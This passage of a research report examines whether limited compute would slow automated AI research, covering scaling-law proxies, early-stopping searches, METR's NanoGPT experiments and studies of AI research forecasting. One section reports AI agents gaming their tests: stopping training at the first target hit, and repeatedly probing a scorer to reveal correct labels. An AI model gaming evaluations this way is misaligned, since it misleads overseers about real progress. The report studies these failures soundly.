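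A model's prediction error at the end of pretraining might be a useful proxy for the results of post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that this error strongly predicts how well the model performs after RL. The relationship was weaker for performance before RL, and it strengthened with more RL compute. If it holds in large models, a laboratory could use the well-understood scaling laws of pretraining to forecast part of the result of RL. But the data were enough to fit the full S-shaped curve only for models with 20 million parameters.

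*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers post-training on preference data, in which a model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. If the optimization effort is large enough, performance grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only about 41 percent. This formula fitted better than three alternatives at each of three model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. That makes the shape of the curve fairly credible, but it doesn't show whether a curve measured at one size predicts results at another. The study also has not yet tested human preferences.

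| Proxy | What it predicts | How far researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of small language models | Best learning rate | Models more than ten times the scale; beat μP |
| First part of an RL run | Rest of the run | Two to three times the compute, same model; close match |
| Small game-playing agents | Settings, model size, final rating | 100 times the compute; rating somewhat below forecast |
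| Prediction error after pretraining | Performance after RL | Only within the set of models studied |
| Small models trained on preferences | Shape of the gains from more data | Same shape at three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters |

For language models, published RL laws support extrapolation to a longer run of the same model but not yet to a much larger model. None of the checks in the table covers a factor of 1,000. Laboratories may have better unpublished laws.

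### What x would have to do

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether experiments must grow with frontier runs as mixed, and think that more research could improve extrapolation from small experiments to large models. The near-frontier form of the research equation determines how much improvement would be enough.

Suppose labor and experiments are complements, and labor is already so abundant that research effort has reached its ceiling. That ceiling is proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments, which changes only with x when the number of chips is fixed. With the illustrative values used earlier (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), a single improvement that raises x from 100 to 1,000 makes progress about four times faster. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress returns to its original pace once algorithmic efficiency, A, has risen about 32-fold. The laboratory ends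 up well ahead of where it would have been, and progress slows from there as it would have before the improvement.

To keep the pace constant, x would have to rise 100-fold each time A rises 1,000-fold. If useful tests now take a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, they would have to take only a hundred-thousandth after one such rise in A.

This is less extreme than it sounds, because better algorithms also make each test more powerful. After a 1,000-fold rise in A, a test with a hundredth of today's chip-hours would have ten times the effective compute of today's test, while the frontier run would have 1,000 times that of today's frontier run. The important question is how fast the smallest useful test has to grow as frontier models grow.

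If a useful test must always be the same fraction of a frontier run, x never changes and the ceiling stays. If a test of today's effective size stayed useful forever, x would grow in proportion to A, and progress could accelerate whenever the returns to research effort, r, exceeded 1. In between, if r is 1.5, progress can accelerate only if tests grow less than tenfold while the frontier grows 1,000-fold.

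Barnett's catalog of pretraining innovations allows a rough check. The compute behind each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year while training compute grew four- to fivefold, which implies that x rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2 a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute in the largest runs grew about 12- to 15-fold a year over the same period. If x kept rising this slowly relative to effective compute, r would have to be above about 4 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

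The check probably makes x look worse than it has to be, because companies with growing clusters had little reason to keep their tests small. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could put a great deal of labor into finding better ways to extrapolate from small tests. No published data show how small a test could have been while still picking the right method.

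## Which methods get more results from the same compute?

Small tests reduce the compute each experiment uses. A laboratory can save more compute by choosing which experiments to run and when to stop them, because most ideas fail and a failing run often looks bad long before it ends. The standard procedures for this come from hyperparameter search, but they work for any list of candidates that a laboratory can rank by a score.

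### Stopping weak candidates early

Successive halving gives every candidate a very short run, drops the worst, and gives the survivors longer runs until one is left. The original version drops half the candidates each round. A common variant keeps the best third and triples the run length, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates it with 81 candidates. If a full run takes 81 units of compute, the budget looks like this:

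| Round | Candidates | Units per run | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, while 81 full runs would take 6,561, or 16 times as much. If the surviving runs continue from where they stopped instead of restarting, the total falls to 297 units, and the full runs would take 22 times as much.

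The laboratory could instead use the 405 units for five full runs. Five candidates picked at random have a 23 percent chance of including one from the best 5 percent, while 81 have a 98 percent chance. But a good candidate among the 81 has to survive four cuts, three of which come before it has had a fifth of its full run.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes when it is safe to drop a candidate early. Each candidate's score varies within a range around its final value, and that range narrows as training continues. Two candidates can be told apart once their ranges no longer overlap, which takes longer when training converges slowly or the final scores are close. For a fixed compute budget, nobody knows in advance whether it is better to train many candidates briefly or a few for longer.

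Their algorithm, Hyperband, avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting points, called brackets. With the same full run of 81 units, there are five:

| Candidates at the start | Units in the first run | Number of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 4 |
| 34 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 81 | 0 |

Together the brackets test 143 candidates using about 1,900 units, a sixth of what 143 full runs would take. Hyperband saves less than successive halving alone, but it limits the loss when early results are misleading. Its last bracket is a plain random search that uses about a fifth of the compute, so even if early results are worthless, Hyperband is at most about five times slower than random search. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that train every candidate to the end, on a range of deep-learning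 and other machine-learning problems.

### Choosing candidates and predicting their results

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next candidate, whereas Hyperband picks candidates at random. It fits a statistical model that predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried setting. Suppose the model predicts an error of 0.25, give or take 0.01, for a setting close to the best so far, and 0.30, give or take 0.08, for one in an unexplored region. A rule that subtracts the uncertainty from the prediction and picks the lowest result gets 0.24 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so it tests the unexplored region next. The new result then updates the model.

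In the studies that Li and colleagues review, Bayesian optimization beats random search on several benchmarks but does about as well as random search when there are many settings to choose at once, unless the problem has a simple structure the method can use. A training recipe for a language model has many settings. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search, notes that Hyperband does well early but can fall behind Bayesian optimization in longer searches because it learns nothing from the candidates it has already tried. Other researchers have combined Hyperband with a Bayesian model to address the same weakness.

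A third approach predicts the rest of a candidate's learning curve (its score over the course of training) and stops the run if the predicted final score is too low. Some versions assume a formula for the curve. This assumption is hard to check, and Li and colleagues warn that performance can suffer drastically if it is wrong. Other versions compare the curve with those of earlier runs. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a preprint about an AI agent that improves a small language model's training code, claims that stopping unpromising runs early made its search up to 2.4 times more efficient. This is plausible, since stopping 70 percent of runs after a sixth of their length, for example, would save that much compute.

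All of these methods fail when the early ranking differs from the final one, as it did when Khatri and colleagues compared batch sizes. They also work poorly when candidates are nearly equal. If two recipes differ by 1 percent and repeated runs of the same recipe vary by 2 percent (one standard deviation), it takes about 32 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. If the recipes differ by half a percent, it takes about 128.

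These procedures save the most compute when many candidates are clearly bad, as in a first search over settings, and the least on a mature recipe where the remaining gains are small. Because the procedures are old, leading laboratories have presumably used some version of them for years. If so, today's pace of progress already includes most of the saving, and automated researchers could not gain it again.

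### Handing the search to AI systems

Hyperband and related methods choose among candidates that someone has already listed, while systems built on language models also write the candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

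Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made a key routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, which is the largest reduction that speeding it up could have achieved. The search took days of automated experiments, where experts would have needed weeks. On a training run that costs $350 million, a 1 percent reduction saves $3.5 million. The routine was also a good target for a laboratory short of compute, because a faster version gives the same answer as the old one, so the evaluator can time it without training a model.

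Most research on training methods needs training runs, and the best-known attempt to automate it used very small ones. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set an AI agent to work on nanochat, his code for training a GPT-2-style model. The agent edited the code, trained for about five minutes, kept the change if the model's prediction error fell, and then tried another change on top of those it had kept. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. If each run took five minutes on one H100 chip at $2 an hour, the runs would have cost roughly $120 in total, not counting the agent's own inference.

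Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the time to train it to GPT-2's level fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had found, for example, that one component lacked a scaling factor and another lacked regularization. The changes carried over to a model twice as deep, but Fortune (2026) describes that model as still fairly small. Schmid cautions that this was not a controlled study.

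The test on the larger model matters more than the count of 20 successes. If all 700 changes had been useless and each had a 2.5 percent chance of looking like an improvement, the agent would still have kept about 17 of them. Some of the changes it kept were just new random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a model's starting weights.

The five-minute limit also affects what an agent finds. In one loop described in *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the agent concluded that a larger ordinary network could not train within five minutes, so it invented a form of memory that needed less compute and shrank the rest of the network to make room. This produced its largest gain. After that, its improvements were no bigger than the noise between runs. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined and transferred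 known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer.

The largest reported gain is on an AI safety problem: training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of giving this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000, which according to Anthropic covers both tokens and model training.

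If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time cost about $17,000, so the agents achieved far more on a similar budget. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning four existing methods while the agents were free to invent their own. The search also needed little compute, since the models had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters and each training run took less than two hours.

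When all nine agents started without guidance, they soon converged on a few ideas. The score rose faster and ended higher when Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different direction. In preliminary tests, agents also did better without a fixed workflow, because they quickly checked an idea's premise before running full training. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent can read the logs of a failed run, find that a bad setting caused the failure, and try again, whereas a search guided only by the score would abandon the idea.

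One of two ideas the agents found on chat data also worked on mathematics and coding, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it had not adapted the idea well enough to the larger model.

### The NanoGPT speed record

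These projects show what agents can find but not how their gains compare with what people would have found for the same money. Such a comparison is possible in the NanoGPT speed record, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The early records mostly used known techniques, while later ones contained more original ideas. One of the contest's inventions, the Muon optimizer, has since been used to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Four records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a human, and METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate.

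METR (July 2026) used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy at any budget below the horizon, and the human is above it. The budget covers experiments as well as the agent's tokens or the human's wages.

METR estimated the human labor from interviews with two leading contributors and from an AI model's reading of the code changes. A 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1 percent speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This implies a diminishing-returns exponent β of about zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

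The estimate of human labor is probably too low. METR counted an average of 24 hours per record from the interviews, but one contributor estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records.

To test the agents, METR started six models from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days. It then reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to remove the effect of noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best, making training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, respectively. At METR's rate, a human with $10,000 would have gained about 4 percent.

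The horizon depends heavily on the assumed human cost. For Opus 4.8, it is $120 if a human needs $1,000 for each 1 percent, and $14,400 if a human needs $10,000. The ranking of the models hardly changes, so the measure is more useful for comparing agents than for putting a dollar value on a single agent.

For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speedup, up to several thousand dollars. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore gained about as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000, although the second increase costs four times as much.

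Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs. The two human contributors made 25 records between them and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, or about $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 worth of labor. An agent that spent $7,000 to $9,000 on experiments achieved the equivalent of one or two human records, so it used at least ten times as much compute for each. Part of the gap arose because some of the contributors' chips were free and the agents had constant access to 32 H100s, which gave them little reason to save compute. METR expects a better setup to cut the cost without adding much to the maximum speedup.

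One of the contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," but *AutoResearch-RL* concludes from its own small-scale experiments that available compute now limits discovery. Both can be right about their own case. A person with few ideas and a two-minute test runs out of ideas first, while an agent that produces hundreds of variants a day doesn't have enough chips to test them, at least until it learns to discard more of them beforehand.

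### Why agents' returns fall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the falling returns with a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot works cheaply but reaches only the lower part of the tree. If *h* is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only humans can reach.

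Suppose an agent can find only 30 percent of the possible improvements but finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and people would find 63 percent for $100,000. For $10,000, the agent finds 19 percent and people find 10 percent. The agent's expenditure horizon is about $34,000, the amount at which both find 29 percent. For $100,000, the agent finds 30 percent. A second agent run of $34,000 would add only about one percentage point, because the first run has already found nearly all the improvements the agent can find.

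In this example, a laboratory does best by spending the first $13,500 on agents and the rest on people. Each new generation of models then brings a one-time jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace. Agents could sustain an acceleration by themselves only if each generation's discoveries made the next generation capable enough to find still more improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on a well-studied problem in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional labor.

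In the model, progress comes from thinking alone, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that it leaves out the compute for experiments. But scarce compute could produce the same falling returns. As a recipe improves, the remaining gains shrink toward the noise level. When the typical gain halves, confirming each one takes four times as many runs, and a 1 percent improvement takes twice as many gains, so each percent takes eight times as much compute. An agent that could think of good changes indefinitely would still appear to reach a limit. METR's curves fit either explanation. Telling them apart would require giving the same agent much more compute for each test and seeing whether it starts finding improvements again.

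### Overfitting to a cheap metric

A search that tries many candidates on one low-compute test will also find some that do well only on that test, and luck alone can cause this. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If all of them were equally fast and their measured times varied by half a percent, the best would look about 1.6 percent faster than average, which is as large as the real gains METR found.

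Agents also exploit the rules of the test. In the NanoGPT runs, one change froze part of the network once the error came within 0.001 of the target, and another stopped training at the first check where the error reached the target. The contest's maintainer rejected such changes as brittle. He would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas but only 50 to 60 percent of the speedup.

The agents in Wen and colleagues' study could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Some agents changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had designed the tests to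 resist cheating but had not predicted any of these tricks.

The usual remedy is a second test that the search never sees. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) uses one for each of its four automated research tasks. In one task, an agent improves a small model's pretraining on web text, and its final model is scored once on different text, where only a real improvement should carry over. Another option is to make agents improve several measures at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted model behavior, scored on multiple safety benchmarks, while largely preserving general ability.

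Cunningham and colleagues consider a broader version of the problem, in which AI systems get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable tasks. A laboratory could then make rapid progress on its internal measures but much less in its products.

Checking results takes compute too, and the cost depends on the size of the test. Forty repeats of an 86-second run on eight chips use about 7.6 chip-hours, or $15 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, forty repeats of a test that takes 10,000 chip-hours would cost $800,000.

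## Would more capable researchers need fewer experiments?

Methods such as Hyperband reduce the compute needed to search a given list of ideas. A more capable researcher, human or AI, could start with a better list and learn more from each run. If this saves enough compute, a laboratory could keep speeding up its research with a fixed number of chips as its AI researchers improve.

### How skill could save compute

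Progress per chip-hour depends on how often tested ideas work, how much each successful idea helps, how many ideas each run tests, how many chip-hours broken runs use, and how long a run must last before its result is clear. The table uses invented numbers to show how improvements could combine if the gain from each successful idea stays the same.

| What the researcher does better | Before | After | Multiplier | Largest possible multiplier |
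|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses likelier ideas | 1 in 50 works | 1 in 10 works | 5 | 50 |
| Tests more ideas per run | 1 | 2 | 2 | no fixed limit |
| Avoids bugs | 30% of chip-hours lost | 10% lost | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reads results sooner | full-length runs | runs a quarter shorter | 1.3 | no fixed limit |
| Replaces tests with theory | no ideas | 1 idea in 10 | 1.1 | no fixed limit |

Multiplied together, these give about 19 times as much progress from the same chips.

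The starting hit rate of 1 in 50 is not far from what real searches achieve; Karpathy's agent kept about 1 change in 35. But the factor of 5 holds only if a failed idea uses as much compute as a successful one, and failures usually use less. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute on each failed idea and 10 on each successful one, because it confirms successes in a larger run. Each success then takes 59 units, including the failed ideas, at a hit rate of 1 in 50, and 19 units at 1 in 10, so the multiplier is 3.1. Even if every idea succeeded, the multiplier would be only 5.9. A laboratory that already stops weak runs early therefore has less to gain from better ideas.

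Better experimental design can answer the same questions with fewer runs. Suppose a researcher wants to test three changes and needs four runs of each version to distinguish a change's effect from noise. Testing the changes one at a time takes 16 runs, four for the baseline and four for each change. She could instead run each of the eight on-off combinations once. Every change is present in four runs and absent from four, so she gets the same precision with half the runs. This works best when the changes do not affect one another, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the components of a language model often interact.

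Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example of avoiding wasted runs. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally take two to three days. This kind of skill can save at most the chip-hours that a laboratory now loses.

Some researchers can tell early where a run is heading. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can too. They collected 682 real training runs and gave 11 models the first fifth of each, along with its settings, description and code. On smooth loss curves, the best model barely beat a curve-fitting program given only the start of the curve. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the model's error was 43 percent lower than the error from repeating the last value, while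 the best curve fitter's was 13 percent lower.

In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose which run in each group to continue. The chosen runs ended very close to the best final result. Continuing the runs that were leading at that point would have used 1.5 to 1.7 times as much training compute, so the forecasts saved 33.5 to 42.6 percent.

Theory can sometimes replace a test. The rules of μP, for example, spare developers most of the search for a large model's learning rate. Zhao and colleagues also trained runs in which a change to the code took effect only after the part of the run shown to forecasters. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered the runs in all 36 pairs that differed in that change. Picking whichever run was ahead when the forecasts were made would have been right 46 percent of the time.

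These savings overlap. A theory that rules out bad ideas also raises the hit rate of the ideas that remain, so multiplying the two counts part of the benefit twice. The total of 19 is therefore too high even if every number in the table is right.

### Why the gain might be limited

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson describes the skeptic's view that researchers must run experiments to learn what works and can improve their use of compute only up to a point. With the illustrative values used earlier (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), a one-time 19-fold increase in useful experiments speeds up progress about sixfold, but the speedup fades unless researchers keep getting better at using compute.

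One part of the gain, a higher hit rate, is limited because the rate cannot exceed 1. The limit is lower still if the purpose of an experiment is to learn something new. A yes-or-no test yields the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. A test that is almost certain to succeed yields little, because it mostly confirms what the researcher already believed. A test with a 1 in 50 chance of success yields 0.14 bits on average, and one with a 1 in 10 chance yields 0.47. Raising the hit rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 therefore gives 3.3 times as much information per run, and no choice of idea could give more than about 7 times as much as the 1 in 50 test.

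Some information may also be obtainable only by doing the run. None of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, including the language models, could reliably predict which runs would fail. All of them lost most of their predictive skill on runs whose developers had logged few measurements.

The main reply is that better ideas can also bring larger gains when they work. If 1 idea in 50 works and improves efficiency by 1 percent, each test gains 0.02 percent on average. If 1 in 10 works and improves efficiency by 5 percent, each test gains 0.5 percent on average, or 25 times as much. The transformer shows how much a single idea can contribute, since by Gundlach's estimates it accounts for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023.

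In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They then tested its proposals with real training runs on tasks it had not seen, measuring how often the proposals worked and how much they helped. For ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, the share of proposals that made the model worse fell from 70 to 39 percent.

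When GPT-6-sol was given 300 past results to learn from, only 30 percent of its proposals made the model worse, but its average gain was about a third as large as the trained Qwen model's. Choosing between the two by hit rate alone would have picked the wrong proposer. For diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise, the trained model's failure rate fell to 8 percent, so almost all further improvement would have to come from larger gains.

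The reply is weaker if large ideas are rare. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It says large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. Anthropic offers this as a reason to expect AI to accelerate research, but this is also a reason to think compute would remain important after automation.

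### Predicting which idea will win

If skilled researchers choose ideas that are more likely to work, they should be able to predict results better than chance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of competing methods from conference papers. A forecaster read descriptions of both methods, without their results, and predicted which would win on more benchmarks. At least one method in each pair came out after June 1, 2024, when the training data of GPT-4.1, the paper's main model, ends.

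The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and combined with a tool that searches for related papers. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. Inconsistency may partly explain this, because a prediction counted as wrong if it changed when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

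For comparison, 25 researchers predicted the results of 45 pairs in language processing. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Even when Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, people were right 60 percent of the time. This fits the skeptic's claim that results are hard to predict, but experts might do better with more time or on their own projects.

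An accuracy of 64 percent saves little compute by itself. If a laboratory can test only one idea from each pair, it finds the better one 64 percent of the time instead of 50, or 1.3 times as often as by chance. At 77 percent accuracy it would find the better one 1.5 times as often, and with perfect predictions twice as often. The potential gain is larger when the laboratory chooses from a longer list. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models with specialized training could match or beat frontier models at this kind of comparison, but it did not measure how much they would help researchers choose what to test.

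Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict how much an idea would change a solution's performance, and in which direction. They tested 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight past data-science competitions, and 269 gave usable results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction correctly for 82 percent of ideas. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.7.

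Using a simple bell-curve model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea ranked highest by the forecasts achieves, on average, about 70 percent of the best idea's gain over the average idea. With ten ideas to choose from, a laboratory picking at random would have to run four or five to do as well. Under these assumptions, the forecasts reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of four to five.

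Two features of the test probably made prediction easier than it would be in a laboratory. Bansal and colleagues had told models to make the score worse when generating half of the ideas, so the ideas varied more than they would have if all were meant as improvements. The competitions are also public, and the models may have learned what works on them. Accuracy still varied widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another.

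All the models underestimated the largest changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. This is partly expected, because a careful forecaster should predict smaller changes when unsure. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a large change, the actual change averaged about 80 percent of the prediction, so its large predictions were slightly too high.

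Forecasts also have to take much less compute than experiments to be useful. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a specialized model that predicted the outcomes of machine-learning programs more accurately than two larger general models and took far less chip time. A laboratory could use it to screen many candidates before running any of them.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to decide what to do next in the middle of an investigation. Anthropic tested this on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track, gave Claude models only the work up to that moment, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion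 or the human's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

The 64 percent comes from moments when the human had chosen badly, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic itself warns that the comparison is not like-for-like. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates applied to the same model, it would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time.

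The second test shows that the judge was not simply favoring other copies of Claude. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess what results they would have produced. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence that the models are improving than that they would save chip-hours.

### Results per chip-hour

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how much compute different researchers need to reach the same result. Its eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, were kept private. In each attempt, a person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the baseline.

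A researcher's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that researcher needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, compared with 49 for the best experts. But OpenAI's older model o1 proposed about 23, and its multiplier was 0.07, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to skill. Some models also put several training runs into one experiment, so their experiment counts understate how many runs they did.

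The gains were much larger in speed than in final quality. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level in less than half the time, but its final improvement over a simple baseline was 14 percent larger than theirs. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months, while their final results have doubled about every 15 months. If this pattern held at the frontier, better researchers would save more compute when reaching known levels of performance than when going beyond them.

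There is less evidence on how much people differ. Jaffe and Sherburn found large variation among the experts, but their multipliers use only the best attempt on each task. Lifland and Kokotajlo's survey asked about a company's overall speed, not about how much each person achieves per chip-hour.

In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was 1.7. Low noise in the tasks may have made this mistake matter less than it would elsewhere.

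Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess (the previous score) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. The researchers estimated that limit by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

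The tasks were easier to measure than most frontier research, since scoring usually took less than ten minutes and each experiment ran on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The multiplier also measures time saved on one chip, and halving the number of chips could have a different effect on a laboratory that runs many experiments at once.

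### Results far from known work

Most of these tests involve ideas close to existing ones. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 33 unpublished pairs, including some ideas written by an AI system, and it was 63.6 percent accurate. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Even these ideas were new ways of prompting language models, a familiar kind of research.

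The attempts in TasteVal also stayed close to known work. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts didn't contain one either. The human experts' submissions also had none, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop and test an invention.

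Lin and colleagues used a language model to forecast each proposal's gain, based on a set of past experiments, and trained the proposer on those forecasts. Testing every proposal would have been too expensive. They estimate that a typical training setup would need 25,600 test runs, costing more than $16 million. As training continued, the proposer moved away from the past experiments and toward ideas that the forecaster overrated. When the set of past experiments stayed fixed, the forecaster eventually ranked proposals worse than random.

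Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the forecaster's records. Predictions could then replace most of the experiments, but only if the laboratory kept running new ones. None of these studies measured how quickly the number of new experiments would have to grow as researchers' ideas moved further from past work, and none tried to predict the success of an idea as different from its predecessors as the transformer was.

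## Do groups with little compute produce competitive research?

Research groups work with very different amounts of compute, so comparing their results is another way to see how much compute matters. University researchers often have only a handful of chips. Chinese developers have more, but far fewer than their American competitors, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

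### Universities and industry

Universities have largely stopped building the biggest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 95 notable models of any size released in 2025, companies produced 87 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

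A shortage of chips explains part of this. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that a typical researcher could use four chips for a few days at a time. About 85 percent had no budget for renting more. The paper also estimated from benchmarks that four Nvidia A100s, which are common data-center chips, could train a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days but would need 170 days for one with 6.9 billion.

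Public programs help, though unevenly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a US pilot program for sharing AI resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence at major conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities also lack the engineers who run large clusters and often choose questions that need less compute, so compute is not the only reason for the gap.

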